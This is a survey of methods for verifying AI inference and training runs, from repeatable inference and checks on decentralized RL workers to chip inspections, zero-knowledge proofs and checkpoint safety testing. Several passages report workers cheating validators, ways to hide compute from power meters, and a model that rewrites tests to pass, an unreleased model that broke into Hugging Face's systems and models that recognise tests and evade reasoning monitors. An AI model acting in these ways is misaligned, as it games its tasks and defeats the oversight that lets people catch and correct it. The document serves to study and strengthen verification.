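*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that avoids tolerances by making every answer exactly repeatable. The request fixes the model, software, GPU type and random seed. The provider signs hashes of the request and the answer, and publishes them with an encrypted copy of both. Anyone who repeats the request correctly should get a bit-for-bit identical answer.

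In 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 chips, every result matched, and varying the number of requests processed together by 20% made no difference. Results from an A100 never matched those from an H100, so verifiers need the same type of chip as the provider. Faulty memory also caused mismatches during testing until Alves and colleagues turned on error correction. Without error correction, an honest provider could have lost its deposit because of a hardware fault.

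Exact repeatability added about 1.8% to response time, while Arun and colleagues' fixed-order arithmetic added 98%. Much of the difference probably comes from Arun and colleagues' more demanding goal of getting identical results across different types of chip.

EigenAI checks inference at two levels. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen verifiers repeat a request, but they can't impose a penalty. If they find a mismatch, or if someone disputes an answer, a larger committee repeats the request inside enclaves as part of a full challenge. The provider loses its deposit unless at least two-thirds of the committee confirm the answer.

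Alves and colleagues do not recommend an audit rate or report measured costs for audits or challenges. Each verifier generates the whole answer again, so if three verifiers each audited 1% of answers, they would add about 3% to the total computing, before any slowdown from enclaves. TOPLOC can check answers faster because it tolerates the small differences that arise from processing all tokens together.

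Repeating the generation from a fixed seed also confirms that the right model chose each word. However, Alves and colleagues want the service to support hard-to-reverse actions such as trading, and a successful challenge may come too late to undo them. A client should wait for an audit before taking such an action.

The timings in the table come from different models and machines, so small differences mean little.

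| System | Extra time per answer | Verifier's work per audited answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE | 4% to 15% | 6 to 27 seconds in an enclave | Rounding errors in bfloat16 can hide attacks |
| TOPLOC | About 1% | 0.08 seconds on a GPU | Covers only the last layer |
| TensorCommitments | About 1% | 0.012 seconds without a GPU | Misses tampering outside the sampled layers and values |
| EigenAI | 1.8% | Generates the whole answer again | Someone has to request an audit or challenge |

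### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and the next update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A false answer can therefore affect the model's weights and all its later training. Replaying an update shows that it follows from the recorded answers, but not that the right version of the model wrote them.

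Generating the answers takes most of the computing, so some projects give this work to outsiders. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from volunteers' machines around the world. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar system that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In both projects, a trusted trainer updates the weights, but the outside workers who generate the answers might cheat.

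Prime Intellect's workers compare the hash of each downloaded checkpoint with the trainer's hash and attach a TOPLOC record to every answer. Making these records slows the workers by about 1%. Validators can check an answer up to 100 times faster than a worker can generate it.

Templar Research uses smaller records of 4 bytes per checked token. Each record is a sum of the 32 largest final activations, rounded and then multiplied by random weights. Validators check 16 positions in an answer. Templar Research calculates that a worker who guessed the sums would get all 16 right about once in 2¹⁴⁸ attempts.

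But workers found ways to cheat without forging these records. Some let a small model write the answer, then ran the required model over the finished text to produce valid activations. Others inserted hints or the solution into the first few words, so the required model hardly had to reason. In both cases, the required model hadn't chosen all the words.

To catch this, validators in both projects check the probability of each word under the required model. If many words are very unlikely, something other than that model may have written them.

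| What a worker might do | Check by Jaghouar and colleagues | Check by Templar Research |
|---|---|---|
| Run the wrong model | TOPLOC record | Sums at 16 positions |
| Let a smaller model write the text | Pattern of token probabilities | Low or median token probabilities across the answer |
| Insert the solution at the start | Only the general probability test | Separate probability test for the first tokens |
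| Stop early to save work | Answer must reach the length limit, or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 10% | Similar test |
| Choose easy problems | Seed determines the problems | Prompt must match the assigned one |
| Report a false score | Score must lie within set limits | Validator recomputes the score |

A false score within Prime Intellect's limits would pass the check listed here. Templar Research also acknowledges that it has not ruled out speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to accept or correct.

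### How many generated answers to check, and when

Jaghouar and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of batches to save time. Templar Research, which doesn't give its sampling rate, has validators check a small sample of workers and answers. Its busiest worker submitted more than 7,000 answers in a round of about six minutes. If such a worker tampered with 70 of them and validators checked 1% of its answers, they would have about a 50% chance of checking at least one false answer.

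Even then, the worker might avoid a ban. Templar Research bans a worker for about two hours after a single failed activation check. The probability test sometimes flags honest answers, so Templar bans a worker under that test only when a "significant fraction" of its sampled answers fail. A worker that inserts solutions into 1% of its answers could stay below that threshold.

The projects also differ in when they check. In Prime Intellect's design, the trainer receives answers after validation. Templar Research's trainer uses new answers while validators are still checking them, so it never has to wait. A false answer can therefore influence one round of training, or about three updates, before validators detect it. Banning the worker doesn't reverse those updates. To undo them, the trainer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training without the false answers.

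Templar Research argues that cheating does limited damage, because workers earn more by staying honest and one bad round did not destabilize training in its experiments. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 13% to 48%. This is good evidence that cheating didn't ruin the training, but a backdoor could leave stability and test scores unaffected.

Tampered answers may be more common in the training data than among all submissions because of how the trainer selects answers. Workers produce three to four times as many answers as the trainer can use, and it ranks answers higher if they have more reward per token. An inserted solution makes an answer both short and correct, so tampered answers may rank high. Validators could reduce this risk by checking more of the selected answers, preferably before the trainer uses them.

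These checks cover the workers but not the trainer. An outside verifier who doesn't trust the trainer would also have to replay some updates and check that the answers came from the right checkpoints. Prime Intellect's relay servers keep only the latest five checkpoints, so the trainer would need to archive older ones for a later audit.

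## Verifying the largest training runs for regulators and treaty partners

Unlike a client who orders a fine-tuning job, a government that wants to check large training runs may not know that a run exists or be able to fix its data and settings beforehand. The developer treats the weights and data as secrets. If the developer is another state, it can also open up the chips, put pressure on its staff and spend heavily on deception, and it may own undisclosed computers.

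Regulators still depend on what developers tell them. Under the EU's AI Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk if its training used more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US order, revoked in 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶. Both relied on the developer's own figures, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

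*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification into two tasks: checking that declared training happened as described, and checking that nobody did any undeclared training, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one. Replay, proofs and light checks help only with declared training.

### Sampling chips instead of steps

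*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the first full design covering both parts. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The design starts with the chips, because a large run needs thousands of specialized chips that few factories can make.

Every AI chip would run approved firmware, the built-in software that controls it. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip, copy the weights in its memory to storage and record their hash where the owner cannot change it. The moments have to be random because a trainer who knew them could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot holds only a small piece of it.

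Inspectors would then pick chips at random from a register of chips and their owners. They would check the serial number, read the recorded hashes and look for signs of tampering. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in its data centre could send the chips to a neutral site.

The number of inspections depends on the chance q that a randomly chosen chip took part in the forbidden run and also holds a snapshot of it:

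q = H/(aTC) · (1 − e^(−fM))

Here H is the size of the run in operations, a is the number of operations one chip can do per day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips the owner has. The first factor is therefore the share of the chips that the run needs. The second is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot in an inspection period of M days, if it saves f per day on average. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to check at least

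s = (M/T) · ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips in each period. This is the detection formula for spot checks again, with chips in place of segments.

If an owner of 100,000 H100 chips secretly trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, the run would keep 314 of those chips busy for a year at full speed. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance of having saved a snapshot of the run in that time. To have a 90% chance of catching the run over the year, inspectors need to check about 63 randomly chosen chips every 30 days, or 771 a year. On average, two or three of those 771 will have taken part in the run.

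| Run | Operations | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Worked case | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs need far fewer inspections. For Llama-3.1-405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the formula gives about 200 inspections a year among 100,000 chips. Saving snapshots less often increases the number of inspections needed. If chips in the worked example saved one every 100 days instead of every ten, inspectors would need to check about 2,800 chips a year.

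A trainer gains little by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors have more chances to visit. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the probability. A snapshot taken before a run passes the legal limit doesn't show a violation, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit. A regulator can compensate by using half the limit in the formula.

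If several owners each contributed a few chips to a shared run, inspectors would have to sample chips from the whole world's stock. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. These are calculations for a system that nobody has built, and the staff would have to grow with the number of chips.

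### Explaining each snapshot

A verifier can't learn anything from the hash of a small piece of a model alone, so the owner has to supply a training record with the settings, the data in order and the saved checkpoints. The verifier replays parts of the record and checks that they lead to the piece of the model found on the chip. Owners have to keep records for small runs too, because a verifier can't tell from a snapshot how large the run was.

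To keep the weights and data secret, the replay would run on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The verifier would supply the hashes, the owner would supply the files, and the cluster would report only whether the checks passed.

Verifying a training run for a regulator or treaty partner is harder than proving ownership of a model, the original purpose of proof-of-learning, because the model's owner has the true training record and can use it to construct a false one. A state might also be willing to spend twice the cost of training to hide a forbidden run. Shavit left it as an open problem to find a method that provably resists such an opponent. The training-data tests by Choi and colleagues, which he helped develop, partly solve it.

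He suggests ways to make forgery harder. The trainer could commit to its data and settings at the start, before it knows what weights the chips will record. It could also be required to start each run from random weights generated from a short seed, so that it can't present one long run as several short ones. Verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

Someone with unlimited access to a chip can usually defeat its built-in security, so inspectors have to look for physical damage. Until firmware can reliably distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling, some chips will need an exemption, and the guarantee will cover only the chips that the owner agrees to enrol.

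### A proof system for the largest runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen parts of the run, to avoid relying on special chips or a neutral cluster. They estimate that designing, making and installing chips for verification would take six to ten years, and states may not trust the few companies that could make them. They think a working demonstration of the proofs could be ready in about three years.

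Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the initial weights and a detailed specification of one training step. The specification, which stays private, lists every operation, the number formats and the order in which the chips add numbers. The auditor can infer the number of layers and the approximate size of the model, but doesn't see the design.

During training, the GPUs hash six arrays of intermediate values in each layer at every step. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-405B, with 126 layers, this comes to about 35 GB of data per step. The trainer links the hashes into a chain.

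A trainer could still invent values that agree with one another. To prevent this, a separate device records hashes of the traffic between the machines, and the trainer's hashes have to agree with this record, which the trainer didn't make. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the device and attaches it to the network cables, while in the weaker version the trainer's own network cards do the hashing with signed firmware.

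Once the trainer can no longer change the chain, the auditor reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed selects steps, layers and individual numbers. The trainer reloads the weights for a selected step, reruns the calculation and proves that the selected numbers follow from the specification and match the recorded hashes.

Each proof checks only some of the entries in a matrix product. If it checks 4,605 entries chosen at random, the chance of missing a change to 1% of the entries is about 1 in 10²⁰. If the trainer changed only 0.1% of the entries, that chance rises to about 1%.

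Unlike earlier proof systems, this one would check the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, including its rounding, so the trainer would prove the calculation it actually ran. But the proofs couldn't use Freivalds' test, which needs exact arithmetic.

The proofs can also enforce a compute limit. The trainer declares a maximum number of operations in advance. Each step proof adds that step's operations to a running total and fails if the total exceeds the maximum.

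### Estimated costs for a 405-billion-parameter model

The estimates assume a training budget of $100 million.

| Item | Estimated cost, as a share of training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible arithmetic | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimated for a faster routine than the current one, which adds 1.6% to 3.3% |
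| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% (81 TB) | Calculated from the size of the model |
| Proofs for challenged parts of the run | 0.33% ($326,000) | Estimated from an assumed proving speed |
| Total | About 2% to 10% | Mostly the cost of reproducible arithmetic |

Only the first row is based on direct measurements of training, and the model measured was less than a fiftieth of the size. The overhead was 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192 tokens.

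The total also leaves out a common way of training large models, in which the GPUs inside one machine split each layer between them. Making the exchanges between these GPUs repeatable slows them down, which could add 6% to 10% to the time for each step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to avoid most of this with a custom routine, and think the GPUs may be able to do other calculations during the delay, but they haven't tested either idea on a full run.

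The 81 TB covers only the weights, but checking the optimizer's update also requires AdamW's two running averages. At the 4.9 TB per full checkpoint calculated earlier, storing 100 steps would take about 490 TB. Once the trainer deletes old weights, it can't answer a challenge about them without repeating part of the run from an older checkpoint. So the auditor has to issue challenges throughout training, one window at a time, or require the trainer to keep enough checkpoints to rebuild any step.

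Over 100,000 steps, the $326,000 pays for 10,000 checks of a single operation, 500 of one layer, 100 of six consecutive layers and only ten of a complete step. A check of part of a step finds corruption only if it covers the part that the trainer changed. If the trainer corrupted 1% of the steps, the ten complete checks would have about a 10% chance of including a corrupted step.

Checking 1,000 complete steps would almost certainly catch that trainer, but would have only a 1% chance of catching a single corrupted step. Each complete proof costs about $14,000, so the checks would add about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget, to the total in the table.

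The proposal doesn't yet cover several kinds of training that matter at the frontier:

- mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token;
- reinforcement learning;
- runs spread over several data centres;
- traffic between GPUs inside one machine, which the network device cannot see.

Hardware faults are another difficulty, because a run of this size might produce between 100 and 1,000 silent errors that look the same to an auditor as deliberate changes. The greatest risk is that the proof itself may turn out to be impossible, which would force a redesign of the system. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the first target is a model with just 1 million parameters.

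### How 500,000 times became a few per cent

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their estimate with a much higher one that they attribute to Baker and colleagues, in which zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The older estimate covers proving the whole calculation, while the new one covers keeping a record of the whole calculation and proving a small sample.

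Much of the new proposal's saving comes from sampling. At $14,000 each, proofs for all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. Even these proofs check only a sample of the numbers in each step. Checking every number would take roughly 100,000 times as much work, bringing the total to more than a million times the cost of training. The proposal therefore offers the weaker guarantee of a spot check, because complete proofs remain unaffordable.

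### Undeclared computing

A trainer could declare one run, pass every check and carry out another in secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues answer part of this objection. They consider a trainer who stays below a legal threshold by under-reporting the declared run, and describe how an auditor would notice:

- If the model is larger than declared, its weights don't fit the committed specification.
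- If the run has more steps than declared, the network device counts too many exchanges between machines.
- If the trainer uses extra data, some batches don't match the committed dataset.

If the trainer uses α times as much data as it declared, a random check of one batch misses the extra data with probability 1/α, so Q checks detect it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Seven checks have a 99% chance of exposing a doubled dataset, and 49 checks have the same chance of exposing 10% extra data. An auditor who cares only about the amount of computing could therefore spend as little as $15,000 to $25,000.

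None of this detects a separate run on machines without a recording device. Shavit's inspectors could find one if the chips are on the register, because they sample chips regardless of what the owner says they were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for known data centres that would hash all data entering or leaving, which the owner would later have to match to declared work. The proposal does not cover computers elsewhere.

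Every calculation uses electricity, so metering power limits how much hidden work an owner can do, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that this limit is loose. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage and the values being multiplied, all of which the owner controls. The owner can therefore run the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for other work while the meter shows an ordinary total.

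In tests on A100 chips, a schedule designed to evade the meter hid work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case, as much as 116% could have gone undetected, a figure above 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format. This upper limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier could repeat the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions applied.

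If the same 5.9% share applied to a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the meter couldn't rule out undeclared work on 5,900 chips, almost 19 times as many as the secret run in the worked case needed. This is an upper limit, and an owner might not be able to use all of it. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place, so a power check has to accompany replay or proofs.

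Finding hidden data centres is harder still. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Governments could keep a register of the chips these plants produce and hold the last known owner responsible for any that disappear. The register wouldn't cover the hundreds of thousands of chips sold before it began, or training on large numbers of consumer chips, which is slower but may be possible. Because of these gaps, inspectors can't guarantee that they will find runs below a certain size.

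That minimum may be high. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international agreements, puts the detection threshold at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but says that the number rests on a single analysis and that the effects of active concealment are very uncertain. At a third of their full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁶ operations in a year, between two and three times as many as training Llama-3.1-405B took. A site small enough to escape notice could therefore train a very capable model.

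Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They don't expect any one method to be enough. They outline an answer to every difficulty they identify, but judge that states could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

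A more recent academic assessment, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), reaches a similar view. Most of the hardware methods it rates as well suited to a treaty are speculative or still need research. The hardware methods that governments could use now would contribute little to a treaty. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation and could also expose a hidden data centre, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the data centre and how loyal those people are.

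## Testing what the model does at checkpoints

A developer can carry out every training step as declared, stay within its compute limit and still produce a dangerous model. Replaying the segments between checkpoints shows that each update follows from the data and settings, but it doesn't show what the model learned from those updates.

Suppose a model in reinforcement learning has to repair a program and gets full marks if the program passes its tests. It can also get full marks by rewriting the tests so that anything passes, and the next update then makes it more likely to do this again. Researchers call this reward hacking. A verifier who replays the update will reproduce it exactly and find nothing wrong. The harm can go well beyond a spoiled test. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI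 To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

Somebody has to run the model and observe it to find such behaviour. Capability tests measure what a checkpoint can do, such as help with making a weapon, and alignment tests measure what it tends to do, such as ignore a ban. Neither reveals how the developer trained the model. As with inference, committed hashes link the tests to the training run. If the hash of the tested weights matches a committed one, the testers did not get a tamer model prepared for them.

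### What prompts a test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that developers' safety policies typically call for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. "During training" doesn't specify how often to test, and developers have based the timing on growth in compute, elapsed time and signs of a new capability.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used both compute and time to decide when to test. It required full tests once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested, which meant either "4x or more in Effective Compute" or "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods". Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing. A model has four times the effective compute of another if it performs as well as the other would after four times as much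 training. Anthropic added the six-month rule because it could not measure gains from things like better prompts and tools.

Which rule applies first depends on the pace of progress. A later version of the policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about 230 days, so the six-month rule would apply first. In the policy's other example, progress is twice as fast, so effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the compute rule would apply first, after about 115 days.

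Anthropic's original policy set the interval between tests at three months, which it later extended to six. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy updates page that it once finished its tests three days late, and that it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Readers disagreed about how firm the new deadline was. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one critic objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether the tests were due, while another reader thought the text already guaranteed tests every six months.

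Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, sets deadlines for publishing instead: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." These reports cover test results, safeguards and the remaining risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they go further than system cards, the documents developers publish with a new model, by also assessing overall risk.

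| Version | What starts the clock | What Anthropic owes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | Full tests, ideally complete within about a month |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Three to six months since the last report | A new Risk Report |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A finding that a model in internal use adds significant risk | A published discussion within 30 days |
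| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0, with the 30-day rule now limited to risks from misaligned models or automated research | As in 3.0, with reports no more than 30 days out of date |

The main text of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains neither the fourfold rule nor the six-month rule for tests. Anthropic says it takes a looser approach to thresholds because the field is moving too fast to specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic must still test the models its reports cover, but those models are already in use, publicly or inside the company. An unfinished checkpoint that nobody uses falls outside the reporting deadlines, even if it is far more capable than the last model tested. Anthropic may well test such checkpoints anyway, but if it doesn't, outsiders can no longer cite a missed deadline.

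OpenAI also started with a compute rule. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to a forum summary titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version sets two levels of capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI can apply the "Critical" rule only if it tests models before they are finished.

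OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. In August 2026, these signs and the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards at every stage of training, and it also began to rewrite the framework. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

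Google DeepMind's framework also has a trigger, called an "alert threshold". Once a model reaches it, company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide capability limits based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, so a developer could track it at every checkpoint. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because the figures come from its internal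 code.

### How much can change between tests

Suppose a model's score on a dangerous skill doubles every d days and tests are t days apart. Just before the next test, the score may have grown by a factor of

2^(t/d)

since anyone last measured it.

| Time between tests | Score doubles every 120 days | Every 60 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.04 × | 1.08 × | 1.2 × |
| 30 days | 1.2 × | 1.4 × | 2 × |
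| 90 days | 1.7 × | 2.8 × | 8 × |
| 180 days | 2.8 × | 8 × | 64 × |

A developer can allow for this growth by setting its alarm below the level it considers dangerous. If L is the dangerous score and the developer needs r days to finish the tests and put safeguards in place, the alarm should go off at

L / 2^((t + r)/d)

Suppose a score of 100 is dangerous, scores double every 120 days, tests run every 180 days, and the developer needs 30 days to respond. Over those 210 days, the score can grow by a factor of 2^1.75, or about 3.4, so the alarm has to be set at about 30. A model that scores 29 passes, and reaches at most 98 by the time the developer can act on the next test. With tests every 30 days, the alarm could be set at about 71.

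Frequent tests therefore keep the developer from acting too soon. In this model, the developer adds safeguards up to t days before the score becomes dangerous, or t/2 days on average. The average is 90 days with half-yearly tests and 15 days with monthly ones. A developer that loses money while it holds back an AI model has a reason to pay for more tests.

The interval need not be fixed. If the latest score is S, the next test has to begin within

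d · log₂(L/S) − r

days. With the same figures, a score of 25 allows 210 days, a score of 50 allows 90, and a score of 80 only about nine. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained a rough form of this idea. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

All of these figures depend on the assumed growth rate. If the score in the main example starts doubling every 60 days, a model just under the alarm becomes dangerous after 105 days, before the next test on day 180. Some abilities don't grow smoothly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The post infers that a model's risk could change over a threefold increase or less,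 which would make a fourfold test interval too wide.

Anthropic's experience suggests that margins are hard to establish. Its original policy included a sixfold buffer. A commenter on *Anthropic Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* took this to mean that a warning should come at no more than a sixth of the effective compute at the danger level. If the next test follows a fourfold increase, that leaves a factor of 1.5 for delays and errors. But Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough estimates.

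Anthropic also found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. It considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. Where such an underestimate is possible, the margin has to cover it too. If a test might capture only half of what a model can do, the alarm in the example has to drop from 30 to 15.

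### Many quick tests and a few thorough ones

Thorough tests take too long to repeat at every checkpoint. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a full assessment meant working out how people might misuse the model, removing safety training that could hide its abilities, fine-tuning the model and forecasting how much it might still improve. Anthropic used a quicker check, based partly on automated tests, to decide when a full assessment was due.

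OpenAI monitors some behaviour continuously. During reinforcement learning, it counts signs of misalignment across training steps and uses the counts when deciding whether to continue or change a run, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. In its monitoring system, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. Likely serious violations go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors.

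Outside experts see far less. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months (24 person-months of work) with access to "selected" checkpoints, according to the announcement quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the assessors' access is too narrow. They can't read the company's internal messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

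If experts examine only the checkpoints that quick tests flag, they will miss every dangerous one that those tests overlook. As in replay, the remedy is to also examine some chosen at random. Here, they are chosen from the checkpoints whose hashes the developer has committed.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea to a model that is still changing, so an argument based on one checkpoint may no longer hold a few thousand steps later, and the developer would have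 to renew it.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* list the main measures.

| Stage | What OpenAI asks for |
|---|---|
| Before a run starts or continues | Several senior managers review the safety argument, and each can veto the run |
| | AI agents and people clean up the training data, and scoring penalizes attempts to exploit the tasks |
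| | Testers use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandbox, the closed environment that is meant to contain the model |
| During the run | Developers track whether the model recognises tests, and set levels at which this blocks the work |
| | Live monitoring alerts a person on call, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time |
| After an incident | Investigators use transcripts that nobody can alter later |
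| | Staff trace everything the misaligned model was used for, such as producing or scoring training data |

Managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

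Permanent transcripts, like the commitments used in replay, don't stop a developer from recording something false. The managers with a veto work for the company, so a regulator would still need its own access to the checkpoints and the test results.

OpenAI had already taken similar steps. In August it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs and tests. By November it had introduced safety cases and was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

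### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might hide an ability or behave better than usual. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 of its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. The problem seems to be growing. In documentation quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

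Testing more often doesn't solve the problem that a model may recognise when it is being tested. If each of ten tests had an independent 50% chance of exposing a dangerous tendency, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. But if whatever lets the model recognise one test lets it recognise all ten, the tests succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 50%. The detection formula for replay doesn't have this weakness, because a false training step doesn't change when someone recomputes it.

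Test awareness does not always make a model look better. OpenAI compared tests with real use and, contrary to its expectation, found that models which often reasoned about what a test required obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in practice, so the tests were useful for comparing models but less useful for predicting how often a given model would misbehave.

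Testing a series of checkpoints can at least show when a model starts to recognise tests, so testers know which later results to distrust. Developers also have to avoid training models to recognise tests. OpenAI recommends never giving the automated graders in reinforcement learning access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. If the graders scored the reasoning, the model could learn to leave its plans out of it, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.
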